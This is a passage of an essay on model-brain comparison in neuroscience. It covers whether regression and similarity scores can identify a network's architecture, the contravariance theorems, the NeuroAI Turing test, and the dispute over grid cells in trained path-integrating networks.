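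Two groups of neuroscientists had already drawn conclusions about the brain by assuming that similar responses reveal a similar architecture. One group argued for recurrent connections in the ventral stream, partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons' responses better. The other found that purely feedforward networks resembled the visual cortex more than networks with branching or skip connections did, and concluded that feedforward connections matter in the brain.

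### Picking one architecture out of six

Han and colleagues used six candidates. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, and CORnet-S is recurrent. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which combines information from different parts of the image through an operation called attention. MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across image patches and mixing it across features. Each architecture took a turn as the target. The target had learned from the same images as the matching candidate but had started from different random weights, so the right answer was a sibling of the target and not a copy. (MLP-Mixer was the exception, with identical weights in both roles.)

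The rest of the method followed Brain-Score closely. Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They fitted a ridge regression from each candidate layer to each sampled unit and took the median correlation on held-out images. A candidate network's score for a target layer was the highest median among its layers.

The right architecture had the highest score for most target layers, but a wrong one scored higher in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. ResNet18, for instance, looked most like CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A neuroscientist recording from ResNet18 would have reported evidence of recurrence, although the network has none. The confusion is understandable, because a ResNet whose layers all share the same weights is equivalent to a recurrent network, but ResNet18's layers do not share weights.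 In other target layers, the right architecture's lead over some of the other architectures was not statistically significant.

To summarise how well a method singles out the right candidate, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index,

$$\frac{R-\bar{W}}{R+\bar{W}},$$

where $R$ is the right candidate's score and $\bar{W}$ is the average score of the wrong ones. An index of 0 means that the right candidate does no better than the average wrong one. A positive index does not guarantee the right answer, however. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.80 and the five wrong ones score 0.82, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.58. The wrong ones average 0.67, so the index is a respectable 0.09, and yet the comparison has picked the wrong network.

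The index was higher in deeper layers. For every target, it was also higher with photographs and synthetic objects than with images of texture and noise. This was true even in early layers, although Brain-Score uses such texture images to test models of V1 and V2. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the other sets had at least 3,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

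Han and colleagues repeated the test with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that involves no fitting. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, each column with its mean subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not. For example, let one network have two units carrying independent features of equal variance, and let another have nine copies of the first unit and one of the second. Regression predicts either network perfectly from the other, while CKA drops from 1 to 0.78.

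CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though some wrong ones came close. The margins grew when Han and colleagues used all of the target's units instead of a sample of 3,000, which suggests that recording from more neurons would help tell architectures apart.

Neuroscientists usually have a broader question than which of six networks they are looking at, such as whether the brain uses anything like attention. No candidate will match the brain in every detail, so a useful method has to identify the general design in networks that differ from the target in other ways. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers on three targets, leaving out the target's own architecture. The two classes did not differ significantly in 10 of the 54 target layers under regression, or in 15 under CKA, so CKA's advantage in the first test did not carry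 over. Even where the class averages differed, scores within each class varied so much that in a comparison of only a few networks, either class could score higher, depending on which networks were included.

### Why a brain would be harder to identify

Han and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how well the method could identify a brain's architecture. Their candidates included the right architecture, which nobody expects to be true for the brain. The activations had no noise and did not change over time. Even 3,000 units per layer exceeded the coverage of real recordings, which by their rough estimate would correspond to between 1 and 200 units. Relaxing any of these conditions should make identification harder. But the bound depends on the candidates. All six had learned from the same photographs, and a hypothesis about the brain that differs more from the alternatives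 might be easier to identify.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests whether the right network can be identified under realistic noise, using behaviour instead of neural recordings. It simulates a task in which people see three items and pick the odd one out. The experimenters reweighted the features of known networks so that their choices resembled people's, and matched the noise to the human level. They then tried to identify the network that generated each set of choices by fitting a linear probe to every candidate. Even with millions of trials, they identified the right network less than 80% of the time. The flexible fit raised the candidates' apparent agreement with people, but it also reduced the differences between the candidates.

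Another of Han and colleagues' results makes it hard to interpret a score as a degree of similarity. AlexNet predicted brain recordings as well as, or slightly better than, it predicted a second AlexNet with different starting weights. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Brain-Score divides by a noise ceiling. Even so, it seems more likely that linear regression understates how similar the two AlexNets are than that AlexNet is as similar to a macaque brain as to another AlexNet.

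### Mapping a model as one would map another animal

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. Like Grujičić, they require a model's variables to correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism. They also require the model to be "runnable", meaning that it can perform the task on new inputs, which guards against leaving out details that matter. Finally, the function that maps the model onto an animal must be of the same kind as the function needed to map one animal onto another.

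The second requirement addresses a common objection to encoding models, that a weighted sum of artificial units is not a neuron. No two monkeys have matching sets of neurons either, so predicting a neuron in one monkey's IT from another's requires combining several neurons, usually linearly. Cao and Yamins treat the linear choice as provisional because no experiment had collected enough data to test it. They suspect that linear maps are too loose, since a linear combination of V1's edge detectors, for instance, need not be an edge detector. Even so, the requirement rules out some models. A network with a single enormous layer can approximate anything that a deep network computes, but mapping it onto the brain's separate areas would take a very different function from the one that maps one monkey's brain onto another's.

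This argument has a gap, because neuroscientists know from common ancestry and development, without fitting any regression, that two monkeys share a mechanism. A model has no such history, so the mapping is the only evidence that it shares the animals' mechanism. It is reasonable to require a mechanistic model to map onto an animal as well as another animal does, but a model with a different mechanism might also meet that requirement.

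Thobani and colleagues, in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, turn the requirement into a procedure. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, as one-to-one matching of neurons is of linear regression. They estimate this class and use it to map in both directions between model and brain, because the responses of two animals would have to predict each other. This is the reasoning behind the two-way regressions that distinguished the topographic network from competing models.

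### The zippering effect

Thobani and colleagues first estimated the class for a simulated population of copies of one AlexNet-like network, trained from different random starts. Ridge regression between two copies did only moderately well in the middle layers, which was surprising because the copies had the same architecture and training. The team traced this result to the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

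Consider two networks that see the same four inputs, made from two variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ that are each +1 or −1. Before the activation function, the two units of the first network hold $z_1$ and $z_2$, and those of the second hold $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. Each pair is a linear mixture of the other, so regression gives an $R^2$ of 1. Now apply the function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The first unit of the second network becomes 2 when both variables are +1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the first network's activations reproduces this, and the best one has an $R^2$ of 0.67. Yet the next layer can recover $z_1$ in both networks, because on these inputs

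$$z_1 = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1)-1 = \text{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)+\text{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)-1.$$

The two networks' activations are linearly related before the activation function, lose that relation after it, and regain it one step later. Thobani and colleagues saw this pattern at layer after layer and called it the zippering effect. It probably explains much of why one AlexNet predicted another so poorly in Han and colleagues' test.

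The simulated networks used softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth, invertible approximation of ReLU. The zippering transform applies the inverse of softplus to the source network's activations, fits a linear map to the result, and then applies softplus to predict the target's activations. It predicted them clearly better than ridge regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better, so the transform's accuracy was probably close to the best attainable. For real neurons, whose activation function nobody knows exactly, an approximate version of the transform reshapes each neuron's responses towards a normal distribution and uses an exponential in place of softplus.

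### Measuring specificity

A more accurate mapping is no help if it also makes unlike things look alike. Thobani and colleagues therefore measured specificity by comparing responses from the same layer in different copies with responses from different layers. For each copy and layer $i$, they computed a silhouette score,

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))},$$

where $a(i)$ is the mean dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies and $b(i)$ the mean dissimilarity to other layers. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A very strict mapping might give 0.7 and 0.95, because it fails to align even matching layers, and its score would be only 0.26. An overly flexible one might give 0.1 and 0.3, for a score of 0.67.

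Both kinds of failure occurred in the simulation. Soft matching, which pairs individual units with their closest counterparts, had low specificity because it predicted poorly even within a layer. The seven-layer network predicted as well as the zippering transform but blurred the differences between layers. The zippering transform had higher specificity than soft matching, the seven-layer network and ridge regression.

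In recordings from six brain areas of 31 mice, the approximate zippering transform again predicted responses across animals better than ridge regression, and soft matching did worst. In human fMRI data from seven visual areas, ridge regression was best on both prediction and specificity. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI, which pools many neurons, may be too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. Regressions restricted to a few units are stricter than ridge, but they lost accuracy and specificity.

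From these results they argue that predicting well and identifying the right mechanism do not really conflict. This is a good argument against the common assumption that stricter methods are always more specific, because a method that does not score two V1s as similar is a poor test of whether a model resembles V1. But their specificity score measures whether a method can tell one layer or brain area from another. Han and colleagues needed to tell one architecture from another, and a method that can distinguish layers or areas may not be able to do that.

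There is evidence of a trade-off for the second task. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well each similarity measure separated 35 vision models by family. The six families were defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. Procrustes alignment, in the table below, allows only rotations and reflections. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no fitting and compares how far apart the two systems place each pair of images. $d'$ is the difference between average within-family and between-family similarity, divided by their typical spread.

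| Measure | $d'$ | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 |
| Procrustes alignment | 3.18 | 0.21 |
| Linear regression | 2.33 | 0.13 |

Soft matching is more specific than regression here, but less specific in Thobani and colleagues' data. The two results are compatible. Copies of one network differ only in their random start, so a good method should discount the differences between them. Families differ in design, and a flexible regression can compensate for those differences. Wu and colleagues used ordinary least squares and only one late layer of each model, so a well-tuned ridge regression might do better. But a neuroscientist choosing between two kinds of network should be more worried by their result than reassured by the one for brain areas.

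Layers and families are also only stand-ins for mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests for mechanism more directly, using a simulated zebrafish whose true mechanism is known. It scores candidate models on how well they predict neural activity and, separately, on how closely the influence of each unit on the others matches that in the simulated fish. It also proposes that low prediction error under a new stimulus condition is a strong proxy for having the right mechanism. Researchers can test that proxy in the simulated fish, but they would have to assume it holds in a real fish, whose true mechanism is unknown.

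### When hard tasks leave few solutions

Regression is too flexible to separate different kinds of network, but this would matter little if only one kind could do what the visual system does. Under what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved versions of this principle in *Contravariance Theory*.

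They compare two networks, $A$ and $B$, by the weighted sums $z$ that enter the activation function at each layer. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, turns one set of sums into the other without losing information:

$$z^B = Tz^A + a \quad\text{for every input.}$$

Strong alignment means that each unit in $A$ has a partner in $B$ with the same values up to a scaling factor. Weak alignment does not always imply strong alignment. The two networks in the zippering example are weakly aligned, but no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

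The two networks in that example could give the same results with different units because the task had only four inputs. On an added input with $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, the next layer gives −1 in the first network and 0 in the second. The first network's result bends along the line $z_1=0$, where its unit switches on, while the second's bends along two diagonals. If the task required the networks to agree on all possible inputs, the second would need a unit that, like the first network's, switches on along $z_1=0$, and such a unit must carry a multiple of $z_1$.

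The first theorem generalises this. It calls a ReLU unit "used" if its weighted sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. (This is weaker than the causal sense of "used" defined earlier, since it requires no particular effect on the output.) Let $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of used units in layer $\ell$ with which a network of the given design can solve the task to within an error of $\varepsilon$. If two networks that solve the task are weakly aligned at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, then the share of $A$'s units with a partner in $B$ is at least

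$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell},$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of units in $A$'s layer. If the task forces a layer of 1,000 units to use 600 of them, at least 60% must match.

A second result explains why two networks would be weakly aligned. If they are weakly aligned at the last layer under comparison, and every earlier layer is minimal (has no redundant units), then strong alignment spreads backwards through all of those layers. This holds for all possible settings of the weights except a set of zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi extend the theory to transformers, though units need not match in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. They conclude that the search for the right metric for comparing models with brains is "a bit moot".

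This conclusion depends on assumptions that nobody has yet checked in trained networks or brains. One is minimality. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably do use most of their units, because adding units, together with data and computing power, keeps improving performance. They have not measured this, but suggest doing so by removing units or retraining narrower networks. Huang and colleagues' walks are evidence against it, since they greatly changed a transformer's representations while barely changing its outputs. For brains, Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal solutions because they save energy. But a brain also has to keep working when neurons die, which favours redundancy.

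Training may also lead to the exceptional settings. Weights drawn at random would almost never land on them, because they have zero volume, but training does not draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect a bias towards these settings, but they leave the question open.

The assumption that worries me most is near-perfect alignment at the last layer. For imperfect alignment, the theory guarantees that the share of units in layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

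$$1-\frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{L_r L_{r+1}\cdots L_{s-1}\,e}{1-\theta}\right)^2,$$

where $e$ is the error at the last layer $s$, $d_r$ is the number of units in layer $r$, and each $L$ limits how much the error can grow in one step backwards. Take a squared error of 0.1, layers of 100 units, a required accuracy of 0.9 and $L=2$ throughout. One layer back, at least 60% of units must match. Two layers back, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for real architectures, so the guarantee may reach further than this or not even one layer. Encoding models of the brain leave much more than a small error unexplained.

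The theorems also assume that the two systems being compared solve the same task. Two AlexNets trained on the same photographs do, and the zippering effect fits the theory well. But a network that labels photographs may not share a task with a monkey that has to find food and avoid predators.

### Judging a model by the differences between brains

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from brains no more than brains differ from each other, a standard that needs no theorem. The researcher picks any distance measure, computes it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal, and compares the two sets of distances. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. The full test also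 requires the model's behaviour to match.

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially with few animals. The main macaque benchmark has two animals, which gives at most two distances between animals, one for each direction of prediction, and two between model and animal. Even if both of the model's distances were larger than both distances between animals, a rank test would give a one-sided $p$ of 1/6, because chance alone produces this ordering one time in six. No model could therefore fail this test at the usual 5% level, so the verdict depends on the second condition.

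Feather and colleagues accept that the test can be too lenient when data are limited. They estimate that models already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on the macaque benchmark and some others. They therefore argue for collecting harder datasets, since the current ones can no longer separate the best models. In other areas, including the auditory cortex and part of the frontal cortex, models remain well below the standard.

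Noise can also make the standard too low. Suppose two brains have identical signals, and each recording adds noise with the same variance as the signal. The two recordings then correlate at only 0.5. A noiseless model that correlates with the true signal at 0.75 correlates with either recording at 0.53. The model therefore appears more similar to each brain than the brains are to each other, although it misses 44% of the signal's variance. Feather and colleagues recommend correcting for this noise, but Thobani and colleagues describe noise in the data used to make a prediction as a major unsolved problem for fMRI.

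*Only Brains Align with Brains*, from April 2026, applies the standard to 47 vision models and fMRI scans of ten people watching short videos. Under linear regression, the best models were at least as similar to individual brains as those brains were to each other in almost every region. Predicting each person from the average of the other nine, which reduces noise, gives a much higher standard, so noise probably explains part of the models' success. In most regions, several models with different designs and training also had scores statistically indistinguishable from the best model's.

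To separate them, the experimenters looked at how each brain region relates to all the others. They used one person's V1 to account for another person's V1, V2, V3 and so on, and called the resulting list of scores V1's alignment pattern. These patterns were similar from person to person and differed between regions. For six regions, the alignment patterns also resembled the pattern of white-matter connections, measured in 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict. The experimenters then correlated a model layer's alignment pattern with that of the region the layer was supposed to model.

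No model's patterns agreed with the brain's as well as people's patterns agreed with one another. The V-JEPA 2 models, trained on video without labels, had the best ordinary scores overall, but they failed the pattern test for most regions. Under regression, they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. A good model of V1 should not do this, because higher areas have more complex features. A layer that contains the features of many areas can predict any one of them without resembling it. The main analysis used RSA, so the result does not depend on the flexibility of regression. It may partly depend on fMRI, since blurring between neighbouring regions would affect the brains' patterns but not the models'.

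*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses a related method, which compares what a model recovers of one brain's responses with what another brain recovers of them. The paper warns that high recovery scores are not evidence that a whole model is brain-like.

These findings are consistent with the contravariance theorems, which apply to minimal solutions to a shared task. The findings suggest that today's vision models and the human visual system are not minimal solutions to the same task. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes that models still score moderately well because natural scenes have strong statistical regularities. Any system adapted to these scenes may acquire similar general-purpose features, and many different computations can be built on those features. If so, a harder task could move a network towards a solution that performs better but works less like the brain.

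## Grid cells: when the best predictor lacks what the circuit has

The medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area that helps mammals navigate, is a better place than V4 or IT to test whether a high-scoring network shares the brain's mechanism. Neuroscientists know several specific facts about its circuit and can look for the same properties in the networks that best predict its neurons' activity. Nobody knows the mechanism of V4 or IT well enough to make that comparison.

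### Grid cells and path integration

Some neurons in this area are grid cells. As a rat wanders across an open floor, a grid cell fires at regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal lattice. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, list four properties that a model should reproduce:

- Each grid cell fires on a hexagonal lattice of positions.
- Grid cells belong to modules. Within a module, all cells have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts so that together they cover the floor.
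- Each animal has several modules with different lattices.
- Other cells, called conjunctive cells, fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

Most researchers think that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. This is easy within a module because, if one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies a step further north, wherever in the room the animal is. But a single module cannot distinguish positions a full lattice spacing apart, so an animal needs several modules. Along a line, a module that repeats every three steps and another that repeats every four can together distinguish 12 positions with seven cells.

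Hand-designed models called continuous attractor networks path-integrate in this way. Their conjunctive cells take input from a grid cell and pass activity to the grid cell whose lattice lies one step further in the direction of movement. According to Dorrell and Whittington, connections inferred from spike timing in animals match this pattern. They also cite a mouse experiment in which removing a type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and impaired path integration. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues cite the same experiment in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), but see little direct evidence for the link between grid cells and path integration, because grid cells are hard to separate cleanly from the rest of the area.

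Hand-designed models have grids built in, so they don't explain why brains use them. Several groups therefore trained recurrent networks to path-integrate and checked whether grids appeared, which would suggest that grids are a natural solution to the task. The networks receive a simulated animal's velocity at each moment and output its position, either as coordinates or as the activity of simulated place cells (place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire at particular places). Cueva and Wei reported square grids in 2018. Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grids the same year, but Sorscher and colleagues found that these scored no higher than smoothed noise. They then obtained regular hexagonal grids by using units whose activations cannot be negative and simulated place cells with an inhibitory surround.

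### A network that predicts nearly everything

Nayebi and colleagues (2021) tested how well such networks predict activity across the whole area, including the many neurons that are not recognisably grid cells. They used recordings of 620 cells from 12 mice foraging in a square arena. They divided the floor into 400 bins and made a rate map for each cell by computing its average firing rate in each bin. The bins played the role that images play in vision experiments. They fitted an encoding model on 80 random bins, then used it to predict a cell's rate in the other 320 from the network's average activations there.

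To choose the regression, they first predicted the responses of cells in one mouse from those in other mice, as *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* later recommended. Matching cells one to one captured about half of the variability, while ridge regression recovered nearly all of it for most cells. For the networks, they used a regression that combines the ridge penalty with one that favours few nonzero weights.

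The candidates covered five recurrent designs and four activation functions, with either coordinates or place cells as the target. The best network had gated units (which control how much of the past to keep), ReLU activations and place-cell targets. It captured nearly 100% of the explainable variance, and 90% when it was trained in a larger arena. Untrained networks did worse. A model made up mostly of grid-like units fitted the area poorly, and a regression directly from the simulated place cells captured about half of the explainable variance. Nayebi and colleagues concluded that optimisation for a task may have directly shaped the area's mechanisms. But they were "unconvinced" that the area is their best network, and they suspected that the available data were too easy a test.

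That suspicion is well founded. They smoothed the neural rate maps, which gives neighbouring bins similar rates, and chose the held-out bins at random. A bin away from the walls has eight neighbours, and the chance that at least one was in the fitting set is about $1 - 0.8^8 = 83\%$. The regression was therefore mostly interpolating between nearby positions. This makes high scores easier to reach, though it doesn't explain why trained networks beat untrained ones.

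A network can also score well in a regression for patterns that none of its units has. Many narrow bumps of activity at different positions can add up to a hexagonal lattice with any spacing. So a network might predict grid cells from several modules without having several modules.

### How often grids appeared, and what was missing

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained over 11,000 networks, using code from the earlier papers and varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser and target. They measured each unit's grid score, which is high if the unit's rate map matches itself when rotated by 60° or 120° but not by 30°, 90° or 150°. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 cm, but few had even one such unit, although the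 search had concentrated on settings known to produce grids.

Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the target:

| Target output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | No |
| Place cells with plain Gaussian fields | No more than in smoothed noise |
| Difference of Gaussians, amplitudes swept over the range where theory allows grids | In 1 run out of 1,086 as clearly as with the next target; not in two repeats with other random seeds |
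| Difference of Softmaxes, well-chosen width | Yes, in a single module |
| Difference of Softmaxes, varied widths and several fields per cell | No |

The last three targets give each place cell a central bump minus a broader one, which leaves an inhibitory surround. A little Fourier analysis shows why this matters. A plain Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ contains waves of frequency $k$ with strength $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$. This is largest at $k=0$, which is a constant with no spacing at all. If the surround has width $\sigma_I$, the centre has width $\sigma_E$ and the two cancel overall, the strength becomes

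$$e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2},$$

which peaks at

$$k_*^2=\frac{2\ln(\sigma_I^2/\sigma_E^2)}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}.$$

With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the strongest wave is about 78 cm long, and doubling both widths doubles that length. The target therefore already contains a preferred spacing, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width they chose for the target determined the grid spacing.

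Nayebi and colleagues had found that networks trained to match simulated place cells predict the mouse data almost perfectly, but Dorrell and Whittington list features of the brain that these networks lack. The networks learn one lattice spacing, where an animal has several, and the experimenter's settings determine that spacing, so it isn't a prediction about the brain. The simulated place cells each have a single field with a surround, all of the same width, whereas real place cells often have several fields of different sizes and no surround. The networks also lack conjunctive cells, and Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that integrates velocity through them.

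Schaeffer and colleagues also say that the networks learn few grid cells, but this criticism is weaker. Nayebi and colleagues counted a unit as a grid cell if its grid score was at least 0.3, and the distribution of grid scores in their best network was statistically indistinguishable from that in the mice. But most of their architectures matched the mouse distribution better before training than after it, so a match may not reflect anything the network learned. The single module is a clearer failure, because the grid cells in one module cannot distinguish distant positions.

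### The reply, and what is still open

Sorscher and colleagues explain the grids by the place-cell activity that the network is trained to reproduce. A hidden layer that has to reproduce this activity through one layer of weights does best by carrying the strongest waves in it. If activations can't be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. They found hexagonal grids even in a feedforward network that doesn't path-integrate, provided it had the same kind of place cells and a nonnegativity constraint. The theory's generality is a strength, but it also supports their critics, because it means path integration isn't what makes the lattice hexagonal.

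*When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) replied directly to *No Free Lunch*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues quote and respond to that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, the reply treated the critique as a complaint about fine-tuning and held that the existing theory already covered the critique's results. It also presented grids that persisted when the target's width varied between 11 and 13 cm, and new code in which plain Gaussian targets produced lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that they objected to the choice of target, not to tuning as such. They varied the width from 8 to 20 cm and again found that grids often disappeared. The lattices in the new code were square, and depended on a different architecture, a high learning rate and randomly silencing half the units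 in one layer during training.

Part of the dispute is about presentation. The highlights of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues list path integration and nonnegative firing but not the surround, while the short summary beside them describes surrounds as essential. On the substance, path integration alone is clearly not enough to produce grids.

Path integration does seem to contribute something, though. Dorrell and Whittington, who favour a model that Dorrell and others proposed, note that training only for a good code of position produces lattices in two groups, oriented 30° apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. They don't think the need for tuning is fatal, since the brain could simply use the right parameters, but they regard the unrealistic place cells as a serious problem. Several modules emerge in two models that are rewarded for separating positions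 only until those positions are easy to tell apart. One of them, from Schaeffer's group, uses no place-cell targets. No model yet reproduces all four properties.

How these networks integrate velocity is also unresolved. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed units from a trained network and found that path integration depended on cells with band-like firing patterns, but not on the grid cells. Nayebi and colleagues had ablated the grid-like units in their two best networks, up to about a fifth of a layer, and performance fell by at most 4%. If disrupting grid cells does impair path integration in mice, as the mouse experiment found, these networks and the brain rely on different cells for it, and the regression scores did not reveal this difference. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025)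 describes a network that path-integrates without grid cells. As that paper points out, brains may still use grid cells for path integration.

### What earns a network its score

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the prediction error of ridge regression that helps explain how a network can predict neural responses well without having the circuit's properties. Let $X$ hold a network's activations for $P$ stimuli. The matrix $XX^\top/P$ measures how similar the activations are for each pair of stimuli. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns across the stimuli, and each eigenvalue $g_i$ measures how strongly the activations vary along that pattern. As before, $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Let $W_i$ be the share of the neural responses' variance that lies along $v_i$, so the $W_i$ add up to 1.

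Fitting ridge regression to all $P$ stimuli shrinks each pattern in the neural responses separately. The prediction contains a fraction $Pg_i/(Pg_i+\lambda)$ of pattern $i$ and misses the rest. Strong patterns come through almost whole and weak ones hardly at all. Squaring what is missing and adding it up gives the error as a share of the variance:

$$\sum_i W_i\left(\frac{\lambda}{Pg_i+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

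If the regression sees only $p$ of the stimuli, the error for large samples has nearly the same form,

$$E=\sum_i W_i\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{pg_i+\kappa}\right)^2,$$

where $\kappa=\lambda+\kappa\sum_i g_i/(pg_i+\kappa)$ is an effective penalty, larger than $\lambda$ because the data are limited, and $\gamma=\sum_i pg_i^2/(pg_i+\kappa)^2$ corrects for the luck of which stimuli were sampled. Everything after $W_i$ depends on the eigenvalues, the penalty and the amount of data. $W_i$ depends only on how the network's patterns line up with the neural data.

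In this example, $p=100$ and $\lambda=100$, $\kappa$ is within 1% of $\lambda$, and $\gamma$ is close to 0, so we can ignore both corrections. Network A varies strongly along one pattern and weakly along a second. Network B varies equally along the same two patterns. Network C spreads its variance over those two patterns and two others. Neuron 1 has 70% of its variance along A's strong pattern and 30% along its weak one, and neuron 2 has the reverse.

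| Network | Eigenvalues | Effective dimensionality | Error, neuron 1 | Error, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For neuron 1, A's error is $0.7\times(100/190)^2+0.3\times(100/110)^2=0.44$, and B's is $(100/150)^2=0.44$. A does well because its strongest pattern is also the neuron's strongest. B matches it because it has a fair amount of variance along both patterns, so it would predict any mixture of them equally well.

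The tie also depends on the amount of data. A's error is slightly lower than B's with 10 stimuli (0.88 against 0.91), but B's is much lower with 1,000 (0.03 against 0.08). Canatar and colleagues warn that rankings of real networks may change with the size of the training set in the same way.

The formula depends on the network only through $XX^\top$, which measures how similarly the network responds to each pair of stimuli. The formula has no term for whether the network has modules or updates its position correctly.

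### Does dimensionality predict the score?

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in 2022 that networks trained to path-integrate predict the mouse data well because their activations vary along many directions, which gives the regression more to work with. They measured this with the effective dimensionality, also called the participation ratio:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

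Effective dimensionality equals the number of directions if the variance is spread evenly over them, and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. They trained the five designs used by Nayebi and colleagues, with ReLU units, and found that those with higher effective dimensionality had higher published scores. They called this result preliminary, which is fair for a correlation across five designs. Elmoznino and Bonner then reported a similar relationship for networks predicting macaque IT, as did Tuckute and colleagues for networks predicting human auditory cortex. In all three cases the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the dimensionality.

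But when Canatar and colleagues compared 516 layers from 32 vision networks with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, effective dimensionality was not well correlated with prediction error. Their formula, which also accounts for alignment, predicted the errors with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2. Dimensionality can fail to help, as with network C in the example, where half of the variance lies along patterns that neither neuron follows. The positive results could still hold for the networks tested if those networks' extra directions happened to be ones the neurons also use. Canatar and colleagues also used a single, very small penalty throughout, so tuning it for each network might change their result.

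They then separated the two influences by computing the error for one network's eigenvalues combined with another's alignment. In IT, a trained ResNet50's alignment gave low error even with an untrained one's eigenvalues, so training had helped mainly by bringing the network's patterns closer to the neurons'. Better alignment also explained why late layers predicted IT better than early ones. In V1, early layers did better because of their eigenvalues. The IT results count against the idea that high scores come from dimensionality alone. But alignment concerns which stimuli the network represents similarly, and many mechanisms can produce the same similarities.

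### Is this Goodhart's law?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024) applies this to the field, with the grid-cell networks as its opening example. It argues that neuroscientists never settled what makes a model good, so they adopted predictivity as a proxy and then overfitted to it. As a result, it argues, their findings now reveal general properties of linear regression and little about the brain. A companion version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2024), more mildly recommends that the field use a wider range of methods.

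The example supports the claim that predictivity is an incomplete proxy, but it illustrates Goodhart's law poorly. Nayebi and colleagues chose among a limited set of networks, none of which was trained on neural data, and they also compared grid scores and tested new environments. The score would still have failed to detect the missing modules if they had tested only one network, so the problem lies in what the regression measures rather than in selection.

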